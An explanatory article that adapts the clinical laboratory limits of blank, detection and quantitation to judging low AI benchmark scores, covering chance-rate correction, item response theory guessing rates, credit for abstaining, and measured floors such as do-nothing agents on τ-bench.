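# When a low AI benchmark score can be trusted: limits of blank, detection and quantitation

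## The three limits in the laboratory and their counterparts in a benchmark

A clinical laboratory states three lower limits for a test that measures how much of a substance a blood sample contains. The limit of blank (LoB) is the highest reading that a sample with none of the substance is likely to give. The limit of detection (LoD) is the smallest amount that the test can reliably distinguish from none, and the limit of quantitation (LoQ) is the smallest amount that it can measure with an accuracy the laboratory chose in advance. Laboratories need these limits because samples without the substance seldom read exactly zero and two readings of the same sample usually differ.

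AI benchmarks have the same problem. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, which a grader usually marks right or wrong, and the score is the share that a system gets right. A system that scores 3% may have a little of the ability being tested, or it may have none and have been lucky. A system that scores 0% may have no ability, or too little for the benchmark to detect. The difference matters most to people who take a low score as good news, such as testers checking that a model cannot help with a cyberattack. The laboratory limits offer a way to work out what we can conclude from a low score. They emerged from a long period of confusion in analytical chemistry.

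### Currie's three levels

In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST), asked what his colleagues meant by a detection limit. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a short retrospective that shares its main title with Currie's paper, describes how he applied eight published methods of calculating the limit to one simple measurement. In that measurement, a detector that registers 10% of decays counts a radioactive source for ten minutes against a background of 20 counts a minute. The resulting detection limits spanned a factor of nearly 1,000. Some of the methods had no statistical justification, or a wrong one, and chemists were using the same words for the smallest amount they could detect and the smallest amount they could measure.

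Currie replaced the single term with three levels:

- The *critical level* is the reading above which an analyst may declare that the substance is there.
- The *detection limit* is the true level that an analyst can expect, before measuring anything, to lead to such a declaration.
- The *determination limit* is the level above which a measurement has a stated relative uncertainty, for which Currie used 10%.

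To calculate them, an analyst needs to know how much the blank readings scatter. The analyst also has to accept some risk of declaring a signal where there is none (the error of the first kind, α) and of missing a signal that is there (the error of the second kind, β). Currie's working formulas use 5% for both.

The number 1.645 follows from that choice, because 5% of values in a normal distribution lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. So if blank readings have a standard deviation of σ, the critical level lies 1.645σ above their average. If a real signal's readings average exactly the critical level, half of them fall below it and the analyst misses the signal. For 95% of the readings to exceed the critical level, their average must be another 1.645σ higher, at 3.29σ above the blank. A signal of 10σ has a relative uncertainty of 10%. These figures assume that the analyst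 knows the blank well from long experience and that the scatter stays the same as the signal grows. If the analyst instead subtracts one fresh blank reading, that reading's scatter adds to the result, and each multiplier grows by a factor of the square root of two, to 2.33, 4.65 and 14.1.

In the radioactive source example, "the smallest amount this detector can see" could correctly mean any of three very different figures. The background averages 200 counts in ten minutes, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the background is well known, the critical level is 23 counts above it. The detection limit is 49 counts above it, slightly more than double, because the scatter of a count grows with its size. For a 10% measurement, the source must add 200 counts, which brings the total to 400 and the standard deviation to 20, a tenth of what the source added.

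NIST also describes a detector with no background. A single count is then evidence of a signal, but a source must average 3 counts for the analyst to detect it reliably, in 95% of runs. Measuring the source with 10% uncertainty takes an average of 100 counts.

*Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data* (Currie, 1999) describes "many years of conceptual and terminological disarray" before the international bodies for chemistry and for standards agreed on a common position in 1995 and 1997. ASTM, a standards organisation, still describes the detection limit as controversial, because the theory is statistical and the people who apply it are practising analysts.

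### The clinical definitions

Clinical laboratories use a guideline called EP17, which the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) first issued in 2004. The current edition is *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (Pierson-Perry, Vaks and colleagues, 2012), which CLSI reaffirmed without changes in 2017 and the US Food and Drug Administration recognises. The guideline matters mainly for tests where medical decisions depend on values close to zero. *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation* (Armbruster and Pry, 2008) points out that doctors act on glucose and cholesterol at levels so far above the tests' lower limits that laboratories could be lax about those limits.

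The LoB corresponds to Currie's critical level, the LoD to his detection limit and the LoQ to his determination limit. With SD for standard deviation, Armbruster and Pry give the first two as:

LoB = mean of blank results + 1.645 × SD of blank results

LoD = LoB + 1.645 × SD of results from a low-concentration sample

The LoQ, which has no formula, is the lowest concentration at which the test meets goals for bias (how far the average reading is from the truth) and imprecision (how much readings scatter). The laboratory sets those goals beforehand, based on what it needs the measurement for. The LoQ can equal the LoD or be much higher, but it can't be lower.

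Suppose a laboratory has a new hormone test. It runs blank samples many times, and the results average 1.0 unit with an SD of 0.6. The LoB is 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.6, or about 2.0 units. The laboratory then runs samples that contain a little of the hormone and finds an SD of 0.8. The LoD is 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.8, or about 3.3 units. At that level the SD is 24% of the reading. If the laboratory wants no more than 20%, and the SD stays at 0.8, the LoQ based on imprecision alone is 4.0 units.

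The second formula is the main advance on older practice. Armbruster and Pry explain that laboratories traditionally ran about 20 blanks and took the mean plus 2 SD as the detection limit, though cautious ones added 3, 4 or even 10 SD. This method is quick, but it doesn't involve testing any sample that contains the substance being measured. Armbruster and Pry quote two toxicologists, Needleman and Romberg, as saying that such a limit "defines only the ability to measure nothing". For example, an analyser with a dead sensor reads zero on every blank, so this method gives it a detection limit of zero, the best possible. Adding more SDs wouldn't reveal the fault, because the SD is also zero, but testing one sample with a known small amount of hormone would.

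Benchmarks can fail in the same way. If a bug makes a grader reject every answer, systems without the ability will score a steady 0%, and the benchmark will look clean.

### Judging a result and describing a test

People often confuse the LoB with the LoD. The LoB is a threshold for results, which a laboratory compares with a reading to decide whether to report the substance as present. The LoD is a property of the test, known before any patient is tested. It is the smallest amount of the substance that the test will detect 95% of the time.

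In the hormone example, a reading of 2.6 is above the LoB of 2.0 but below the LoD of 3.3. It counts as a detection because blanks exceed 2.0 only one time in twenty. If a laboratory required readings to reach the LoD instead, it would miss half of all samples whose true level is exactly 3.3, which the test is supposed to detect.

A reading of 1.5 lies below the LoB, but the sample may still contain some hormone. A sample whose readings average 2.5 contains some, yet about a quarter of its readings will fall below 2.0. The laboratory can conclude only that the sample probably contains less than the LoD, because a sample at that level would read below the LoB just 5% of the time. If a test has a high LoD, a sample with a negative result could still contain quite a lot of the substance, and a laboratory that never established an LoD cannot tell how much.

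Even careful studies can blur these terms. In *Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers*, Demos, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) followed EP17 to test a kit for proteins that leak into the blood after brain injury. Most of them work for the kit's manufacturer. They describe the LoB as the lowest concentration that one can reliably distinguish from a blank, which is close to EP17's meaning of the LoD. Their LoD is the 95th percentile of the results from low samples, which doesn't depend on the LoB. The numbers may be perfectly usable, but a reader who assumed the standard definitions would misread them.

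### How laboratories establish the limits

The formula for the LoB holds only if blank results follow a bell curve, and often they do not. One reason is that many analysers report every small signal as zero, so results pile up there. Armbruster and Pry recommend working from the raw signal where possible. When the distribution is lopsided, EP17 lets the laboratory instead sort the results from lowest to highest and take the value that 95% of them do not exceed as the LoB.

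*Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma* (Yang, Chiu and colleagues, 2017) lists every blank result, so readers can check the calculation. The blanks were 60 samples of a salt solution with no tau, a protein that damaged neurons release. The LoB is the value at rank 0.95 × 60 + 0.5, or 57.5, halfway between the 57th result (0.00 picograms per millilitre) and the 58th (0.02). That puts the LoB at 0.01, and three of the 60 blanks, exactly 5%, lie above it. Most of the blanks clustered around −0.10, with a thin tail up to 0.04. The bell-curve formula gives an LoB of about −0.03 for the same results. Five blanks, or 8%, exceed that, so the formula would have allowed more false detections than the intended 5%.

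Their LoD is less well supported. Yang and colleagues spiked 60 samples with 0.1 picograms of tau per millilitre, found an SD of 0.01, and calculated the LoD as 0.01 + 1.645 × 0.01, or 0.026. This assumes that results for a sample at 0.026 would scatter as little as those for the spiked samples, which held about four times as much tau. But results for the blanks scattered more than three times as much as those for the spiked samples. Under EP17, the laboratory checks a provisional LoD by running samples prepared at that concentration. If more than 5% of the results fall below the LoB, the LoD is too low and the laboratory has to repeat the work with a more concentrated sample.

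Both the number and the variety of results matter. Armbruster and Pry give 60 replicates (repeat measurements) as the practical number for a manufacturer establishing a limit, and 20 for a laboratory verifying the manufacturer's figure. The manufacturer should also use at least two instruments and two lots of reagent, the chemicals that the test consumes, because customers' instruments and reagents will vary too. For verification, CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide* accepts one instrument and one reagent lot but still requires at least two different blank samples and at least three days. Twenty readings of one tube in one afternoon would not be enough, because they would show how steady the instrument is but not how blanks differ from one another or how the test drifts over a week.

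A laboratory that verifies a limit also has to allow for chance in a small study. *Performance evaluation of the high sensitive troponin I assay*, a study of a test for heart damage, took 24 blank measurements and accepted the manufacturer's LoB if at least 86% fell at or below it. Requiring a strict 95% would reject many correct claims.

In *Analytical measuring interval, linearity, and precision of serology assays*, Haynesworth, Kemp and colleagues (2024) ran a full study of this kind on four tests for antibodies against the COVID-19 virus. For blanks, they used plasma from five people who had given blood before December 2019. They tested each plasma twice a day for three days with each of two reagent lots, then ranked the 30 results from each lot. For the LoD, they diluted a reference serum into five negative plasmas and took 90 measurements. For the LoQ, they took 72 measurements on four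 somewhat stronger samples. They raised the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.655, a small correction that EP17 prescribes because the SD is an estimate. When the two lots gave different limits, they used the higher one for the test.

For one of the four tests, the LoB was 3.0 units per millilitre, the LoD was 4.1, and the LoQ was 27.1, based on goals of at most 15% bias and at most 20% scatter. For a result between 4.1 and 27.1, a doctor could say that the patient had antibodies but should not rely much on the number. Part of that gap may come from the study's design, because all the LoQ samples averaged between 26.6 and 29.1 units and the test might have met the goals at somewhat lower levels. The LoBs of the four tests ranged from 1.9 to 242.2 units on the same scale, in the same laboratory and under the same protocol, so one test's LoB could not have been predicted from another's.

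The LoB depends on the choice of blank as well as the arithmetic. Plasma from before the pandemic lacks the antibodies being tested for but contains everything else in a patient's plasma, including whatever might stick to the test plate and produce a false signal. Yang and colleagues used a salt solution that contains none of the other proteins in blood, though their test is for use on blood. Armbruster and Pry ask for blanks that behave in the test as patient specimens do. An LoB measured with a cleaner liquid may come out too low.

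A limit can also change after a laboratory has measured it. Kaudela, Taavitsainen-Wahlroos and Hanski (2026), in *Limit of Blank Variability as a Determinant of Analytical Sensitivity*, developed a DNA test for a bacterium that infects the lungs and found that the LoB varied up to fourfold between reagent lots. They concluded that each lot needs its own LoB and LoD.

### Functional sensitivity

The most widely used goal for imprecision comes from thyroid medicine. It is expressed as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a result divided by its mean. The pituitary gland stimulates the thyroid with a hormone called TSH, and when the thyroid is overactive, TSH falls almost to zero. To recognise the disease from TSH alone, a test has to distinguish the low end of the healthy range, around 0.3 to 0.4 milli-units per litre, from values far below it. Spencer (2025), in *Assay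 of Thyroid Hormone and Related Substances*, reports that the first tests were unreliable below about 1.0. Manufacturers sold later, better tests as "sensitive", "highly sensitive", "ultrasensitive" and "supersensitive", terms with no scientific definition.

Specialists answered with *functional sensitivity*, the lowest concentration that a test measures with a CV of 20%. At that level a typical reading is off by a fifth. The review *Current status and performance goals for serum thyrotropin (TSH) assays* (1996) recommended that laboratories determine it by running pools of human serum in random order, ten or more times, over six to eight weeks. The period is that long because doctors retest outpatients at roughly that interval and because, as Spencer notes, precision at low concentrations erodes over time as reagent lots change. The review also urged manufacturers to advertise the sensitivity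 that ordinary laboratories achieve rather than figures from ideal conditions. According to CDC's *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone*, which describes the method used in a US national health survey, the American Thyroid Association formally recommended functional sensitivity.

Functional sensitivity gave laboratories a common measure for ranking the generations of TSH tests. It was about 1.0 for the first generation, about 0.1 for the second and about 0.01 for the third, which Spencer describes as today's standard of care.

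Unlike a full LoQ, functional sensitivity ignores bias, so a test that always read exactly double the true value would pass with a CV of zero. Spencer still considers functional sensitivity more stringent, because the usual LoQ does not require human serum or a realistic period of time.

### From samples to systems

To produce a benchmark score, a tester gives a system a series of items in a fixed format, with fixed tools and a fixed budget of time or text. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at the same item may have a different result. A grader marks each attempt as a success or failure. The grader is an answer key for multiple-choice questions and usually a set of automatic checks for programming tasks. For open questions, it may be a person or another model. The tester then averages the marks. With several attempts per item, some testers average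 over all of them, and others count an item as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, a metric called pass@k.

A system without the ability can still gain marks by guessing. On questions with four options, a system that guesses uniformly has an expected score of 25%, the *chance rate*. It can also gain marks from a *false pass*, where the grader marks an item as solved although the system did not solve it, perhaps because the automatic checks were too lax. A *blank*, which in the laboratory is a sample with none of the substance, is here a system, or a way of running one, that lacks the ability but takes the test in the normal way. The average score of a blank is the *floor* of the benchmark. The LoB lies above the floor because a blank sometimes scores above its average by chance.

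If blanks average 25% on a four-option benchmark, with an SD of 3 percentage points between tests, the LoB is 25 + 1.645 × 3, or about 30%. If weak systems vary by the same amount, the LoD is about 35%. A score of 28% is above the blanks' average but below the LoB, so it doesn't show that a system has the ability. It doesn't show that the ability is missing either, because a system with a true expected score of 31% or 32% would score 28% fairly often. A tester could correctly report that the result was no better than chance, but could easily be wrong to conclude the same about the system.

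The table sets out the counterparts. "Doubtful" marks the pairs where the likeness may not hold.

| In the laboratory | In a benchmark | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Ability under test | Doubtful |
| True concentration | True level of ability, stated as an expected score | Doubtful |
| Patient's sample | System under test | Close |
| Blank sample | Blank system, or a way of running a system without the ability | Doubtful |
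| Sample with a known small amount | System with a known slight ability | Doubtful |
| Replicate | Repeated test of the same system | Doubtful |
| Instrument and reagent lot | Test format, grader and particular set of items | Close |
| Reading | Observed score | Close |
| Signal from a blank | Lucky guess or false pass | Close |
| LoB | Score that a blank exceeds in no more than 5% of tests | Close, given a blank |
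| LoD | Smallest true level that gives a score above the LoB in at least 95% of tests | Close, given a scale of ability |
| LoQ | Smallest true level at which the score also meets preset goals for bias and imprecision | Close, given a scale of ability |

A "repeated test" can reuse the same items or draw new ones of the same kind. Running the same items again with fresh attempts shows how much the system's own randomness moves the score. Drawing new items also shows how much the score depends on the particular items in the set. Repeating the same items a hundred times is like verifying a blood test with a single reagent lot, because the results may agree closely and still shift with the next lot.

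Blanks are harder to find for a benchmark than for a laboratory test. Haynesworth and colleagues could use plasma from before the virus began to spread, and be sure that it held no antibodies from an infection. For an ability such as reasoning or programming, it is much less obvious which system has none of it and can still take the test. For multiple-choice items, a random guesser's average score can serve as a substitute, and we can calculate it from the number of options without running a system.

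## The view that the floor is the chance rate and can be subtracted

On one view, the answer format of a multiple-choice benchmark fixes its floor at the chance rate. A tester can therefore subtract 25 percentage points from a score on four-option items and treat the rest as ability. The chance rate takes no work to find and is the same for every system that takes the test. Unlike a fresh blank reading in the laboratory, it has no scatter, so subtracting it adds none to the result.

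### Two formulas for one correction

The idea comes from school examinations. According to Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, critics of early multiple-choice tests complained that examinees could get answers right by guessing. Test designers responded with a penalty for wrong answers. They assumed that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. With m options, each lucky guess then comes with m − 1 unlucky ones on average, so the number of wrong answers gives an estimate of how many right answers were luck:

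corrected number right = R − W/(m − 1)

Here R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, with skipped items counted as neither. In Frary's example, an examinee takes a test of 50 five-option items, gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and skips 13. Twelve wrong answers imply 15 guesses, 3 of them correct, so the corrected score is 25 − 3 = 22.

Leaderboards usually start from the score instead. A letter in Times Higher Education derives their formula for an exam of 100 five-option questions. If a student knows M answers and guesses the rest, the average score is S = M + (100 − M)/5. Solving for M gives (S − 20) × 5/4. For any chance rate c, the same steps give:

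chance-corrected score = (score − c)/(1 − c)

The penalty formula and the rescaling formula give the same score when the test-taker answers every item. If a share s of the answers is right, 1 − s is wrong, and the penalty formula gives s − (1 − s)/(m − 1) per item. This simplifies to the rescaling formula, (s − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m), where 1/m is the chance rate. For example, a system that answers 40 of 100 four-option items correctly gets 60 wrong. The penalty formula gives 40 − 60/3 = 20, and the rescaling formula gives (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20%. If the assumption holds, about 20 of the right answers came from knowledge and the other 20 from guessing.

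The two formulas give different results if the test-taker skips items. The penalty formula gives Frary's examinee 22 out of 50, or 44%. The rescaling formula lowers the raw score from 50% to 37.5%, because it deducts for guesses that the examinee never made.

### From examinations to leaderboards

The SAT, the American college admission test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for questions with five options. Inside Higher Ed reported that students strategized about when they had ruled out enough options to make a guess worthwhile. In 2014 the College Board announced that it would drop the penalty starting in 2016 (Associated Press, 2014). Medical schools in several countries have widely used the penalty formula in progress tests, which repeatedly measure students against the standard expected at graduation.

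AI researchers adopted the rescaling formula for collections of benchmarks with different chance rates. BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks from 2022, used a general version of it. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives this version as (raw − low)/(high − low), where "low" can be the score from random guessing. Human experts would score close to 100 on this scale, but *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models of 2022 averaged less than 20.

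*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, subtracted the chance rate, c, question by question on 62 BIG-bench tasks with between two and 34 options. It did not then divide by 1 − c, so a perfect score became 50% on a two-option task and 97% on a 34-option one. The adjusted scores still correlated better with model size than the raw scores did.

The best-documented case is the Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first version showed raw scores. In 2024, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced that the second version would rescale each benchmark's scores before averaging them, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect score. Average raw scores had made MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly have ten options, look harder than GPQA, a set of graduate-level science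 questions with four. After rescaling, GPQA was clearly harder, because most models scored close to chance on it.

On a single benchmark, rescaling can't change the ranking, since it shifts and stretches every score alike. It can change an average across benchmarks, because it doubles differences on a two-option test and leaves those on a free-response test as they were. Hugging Face illustrates this with two imaginary models, though its arithmetic contains a slip. Model A scores 0 on a free-response test and 52 on a two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw average, by 26 to 25. On the two-option test, A's corrected score is 4 and B's is −20, so A still leads on the corrected average, by 2 to −5. But the leaderboard replaced every score below chance with 0, as its staff explained in *Raw results to normalized results*, a forum thread started by the user Ilyasch2.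 This raises B's average to 5 and puts B ahead.

That rule also raises the floor again, because it keeps the results of lucky guessers and discards those of unlucky ones. On 100 four-option items, random guessers would average about 2.3 on the corrected scale instead of 0.

Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Every Wrong Answer Counts* that raw accuracy remains the common way to report multiple-choice results. Someone who sees a score of 30% therefore usually has to look up the number of options and subtract the chance rate.

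### The spread that remains

Subtracting the chance rate moves a guesser's average score to 0 but doesn't reduce the variation due to luck. On 100 four-option items, guessers average 25% with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Subtracting 25 doesn't change the standard deviation, and dividing by 0.75 increases it to 5.8. In general, the correction multiplies the standard error, which is the standard deviation of a score between tests, by 1/(1 − c), where c is the chance rate. This factor is 2 for two options, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten.

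The correction increases the gap between an able system and a guesser by the same factor, so ability is no easier or harder to detect. But it can make a lucky result look more meaningful. About 4.5% of guessers get at least 33 of the 100 items right, and a raw score of 33% becomes a corrected score of nearly 11%. Someone who thinks that 0 now means "no ability" would take that for a small amount of knowledge. Frary warns against the widespread belief that the correction removes gains from lucky guessing. A tester still needs an LoB, which for uniform guessers can be calculated from the chance rate and the number of items.

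### Mixed formats and free responses

If items have different numbers of options, the test's chance rate is the average of the items' chance rates. Frary recommends applying the penalty item by item, so the penalty for a wrong answer is a full point on a two-option item and a ninth of a point on a ten-option item.

The Open LLM Leaderboard subtracted a flat 10% from MMLU-Pro scores as the chance rate, which assumes that every question has ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a user called ekurtic pointed out that only 83% do and the rest have three to nine. From those figures, the true chance rate must lie between 10.2% and 14.0%, so a random guesser could have averaged up to 4.4 on a scale where guessing was supposed to give 0. The staff agreed that correcting for each question's number of options was a good approach, but later closed the thread for inactivity.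 In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, a thread by the user recojt, they acknowledged a similar approximation for puzzles about the location of objects, which have two to five options although the leaderboard assumed five.

Free-response items have no list of options, and Hugging Face left their scores unchanged, which treats the chance rate as zero. The real rate is close to zero but seldom exactly zero. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a uniform guesser has a one in a thousand chance of being right. A system that favours small round numbers may do better, depending on which answers the test's writers chose. Graders also make mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that language models grade some benchmarks and may occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct. A tester can't work out from the answer format alone how often lucky guesses or grading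 errors occur.

### Partial knowledge and other habits

The main objection to the correction is that test-takers who don't know an answer seldom guess uniformly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that examinees either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, listed partial knowledge, preferences for certain answer positions and differing willingness to gamble among the factors that undermine this assumption.

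In Frary's example of partial knowledge, an examinee doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option items but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points, which is 11% of the items. This score reflects the knowledge used to rule out options, but it would be wrong to conclude that the examinee knows 11% of the answers.

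Mistaken beliefs can pull a weak system's score below chance when a wrong option is especially tempting to someone who half understands the subject. A habit of favoring certain answer positions can push a score above or below chance. A model that always picks option A scores 30% if A is right on 30 of 100 items, and it will get the same score every time the test is repeated.

When language models don't know an answer, they clearly don't guess uniformly. Fei and colleagues recorded how 189 models distributed their preferences over the options of 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. When they estimated the models' ability from wrong answers alone, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from the full data. Knowing which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the information that an item gave about the model's ability, whereas it would have added none if models guessed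 uniformly whenever they didn't know.

This result covers models of all strengths, which answered without writing out any reasoning, so it doesn't show how far a system with no relevant ability would depart from the chance rate. Fei and colleagues also gave each model its own pattern of fallback guesses for items that were too hard for it. This improved predictions of right and wrong answers only from 83.8% to 84.0%.

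Lord still defended the penalty formula. According to Frary's summary, Lord proved that it gives better estimates of ability if examinees would otherwise have guessed at random on the items they skip. This defence does little for a benchmark on which systems answer every item, because the corrected score then contains the same information as the raw score.

### Estimating a guessing rate for each item

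Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, offers a way to keep the subtraction and drop the assumption of uniform guessing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together, from a table of who got what right. In the three-parameter version, the probability that a system with ability θ answers an item correctly is:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

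The *guessing parameter* c is the probability of a correct answer at which the curve flattens out for very weak systems. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes it as the chance of success for a minimally capable model. The difficulty b is the ability at which the probability is halfway between c and 1, and the discrimination a is how steeply the curve rises at that point. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same curve to whole benchmark scores, because random guessing lifts them above zero.

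Rearranging the equation gives the rescaling formula, (P − c)/(1 − c), on one side, but c now comes from data and can vary from item to item. A four-option item with two absurd options might have a c of 0.5.

The guessing parameter, c, can be estimated reliably only if some systems in the table are far too weak for the item, and on easy items there may be none. Fei and colleagues describe guessing parameters as usually poorly identified, meaning that quite different values fit the data about equally well. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, had results from more than 3,000 models but excluded the weakest 0.1%, the models most like blanks, because their near-zero results made the estimates unstable. When Li and colleagues removed the guessing parameter, ability estimates got worse on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and results on the other four were mixed.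 They caution that c may reflect memorised answers, prompting or learned shortcuts as well as literal guessing.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated guessing rates for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They added a fourth parameter, an upper limit below 1 for items that even strong models get wrong. The averages for some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Format | Average estimated guessing rate |
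|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | Multiple choice | 26.2% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 23.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 15.2% |
| GSM8K | Free response, mathematics | 14.9% |
| MATH | Free response, mathematics | 6.7% |

The estimates for ARC-C and MMLU are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPQA Diamond also has four options, but its estimate is ten points lower. If weak models do score about 15% there, perhaps because the wrong options are tempting, then subtracting 25% hides their first ten points of improvement.

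Zhou and colleagues also found many items with unusually high guessing rates, and suggest that models may have seen these questions or their answers in training. One multiple-choice question on what Wilder Penfield's brain-stimulation studies imply about forgetting had an estimated rate of 75%, and its content is available online. The estimated rate for a task of sorting 19 words alphabetically was 0.3%.

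These estimates rest on only 12 models, so each item has 12 right-or-wrong marks from which to estimate four parameters. Zhou and colleagues included four of the models as relatively weak. If all four got an item right, it may have been easy, the models may have memorised it, or they may have been lucky. Luck can't explain the average guessing rate for GSM8K, because nobody guesses the numerical answer to 15% of school mathematics problems. A high guessing rate is a good reason to check an item for leaked answers, but a tester shouldn't subtract it as though it were the score of a system without the ability.

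### Credit for "I don't know"

The floor described so far applies to a system that answers every item. Most benchmarks encourage this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited ones, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, that mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Under this scoring, guessing can raise a system's score but can't lower it.

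If a system abstains on some items, subtracting the chance rate overcorrects. Suppose a system without the tested ability says "I don't know" on half of 100 four-option items and guesses the rest. It scores 12.5% on average, which the rescaling formula turns into −17%. The penalty formula deducts points only for wrong answers, not for abstentions, so it gives the correct score of 0.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that benchmarks state a confidence target in their instructions and penalise errors so that a system scores best by abstaining whenever its confidence is below the target. For instance, a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Frary mentions an older alternative that gives points for skipped items instead of deducting points for wrong answers. The table shows the average scores two kinds of blank would get on 100 four-option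 items under each rule, with 1 point for every right answer.

| Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Blank that always guesses | Blank that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| −1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 25 | 25 |
| −3 | 0 | −200 | 0 |

If a wrong answer loses a third of a point, or an abstention earns a quarter of a point, the blank that guesses and the blank that abstains have the same average score. Only the guesser's score varies by luck, so a blank that abstains more often has a lower LoB. Under the other two rules, the floor also depends on how often a blank guesses.

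Experience with students suggests that this willingness varies. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* describes how risk-averse medical students tend to choose the "question mark" option even when they have partial knowledge. *The don't know option in progress testing* presents the choice of scoring method as one between bias and random error. Allowing abstention makes scores depend partly on attitudes to risk, and making everyone answer adds luck. A tester who gives AI systems credit for abstaining would have to find out how often a system without the tested ability abstains, because that rate can't be calculated from the number of options.

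## The view that the floor must be measured on systems without the ability

A tester can only find out how often a system without the ability (a blank) abstains, or which wrong options it tends to choose, by running one. On a second view of the floor, the same is true of a blank's whole score. The chance rate is the score expected from an imaginary guesser, and a real blank's average score on the actual items, with the actual grader, can be far above or below it.

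Laboratories run blank samples because nobody could work out from a test's design how much false signal ordinary plasma will give. Benchmarks can also give unearned marks that the chance rate doesn't include. The options may contain cues. If the right answer is the longest option on 40 of 100 four-option items, a system that always picks the longest option scores 40% instead of the 25% expected from random guessing. A lenient grader may accept an answer because it sounds confident. A task may also be flawed, so that its checks pass whatever the system does.

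The tester can find the LoB by ranking the scores from many runs of the blank, as laboratories do. But some blanks give identical answers on every run, so their scores vary only when the items change. With these blanks, the tester has to draw new items or estimate the variation from the number of items.

### What each blank leaves in

Blanks differ in what they take away from a normal run, and therefore in which unearned marks they can reveal.

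| Blank | What it removes | What can still earn marks |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | All use of the question and the options | Luck, a grader that accepts anything |
| A constant answer | Any response to the question | An uneven answer key, a grader's preference for a certain style |
| Question hidden, options shown | The question | Cues in the options, knowledge about the options, memory of the test |
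| Image withheld | The image | Hints in the text, general knowledge, memory of the test |
| An agent that does nothing | All actions | Tasks that pass the checks before anyone has touched them |
| Answers shuffled between tasks | The link between an answer and its task | Habits that suit many tasks at once |

Testing with random answers is only slightly better than calculating the chance rate. Running a random guesser through the real grader will expose a miscounted set of options or a grader that accepts anything, but it can't reveal cues because the guesser ignores them.

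Hiding the question is a better way to find cues, because the guesses come from the system under test and reflect its own tendencies. If a model scores 40% on four-option items without seeing the questions, something in the options or in its memory raises its score 15 points above chance. Some of that gain may come from the ability being tested. If three options are false statements about enzymes and the fourth is true, a biochemist could pick the true one without seeing the question. So hiding the question doesn't turn a capable model into a proper blank, and its score probably overestimates what a system without the knowledge would get.

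Withholding the image from a visual test has a similar problem. A model asked to name the colour of a banana in a photograph will usually be right without the photograph. Those marks belong to the floor if the tester wants to measure sight, but they are part of the ability if the tester wants to measure general knowledge, so the tester has to decide what the ability is before choosing a blank.

### Agents that do nothing

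The gap between the chance rate and a measured floor is especially wide on τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agent has to follow company rules and can change records in a database. The tasks offer no options to guess among, so the chance rate is practically zero. Yet *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the retail tasks. Another blank, which outputs all the data, scores 40% and 9.6%.

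In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. The grader checks that the database ends up in the right state and that the agent has given any required text. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and this task requires no text, so an agent that does nothing passes. The blank that outputs everything also passes tasks that require a trivial piece of text, such as the number 4.

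A stricter grader wouldn't necessarily help. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of τ-bench's grader on recorded runs. The grader passed a correct run, failed the same run after the researchers corrupted a single database entry, and failed a run with the wrong answer text. But it still passed an empty run on 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The earlier study found 6.0%, about two tasks more, perhaps because the two studies used different versions of the tasks.

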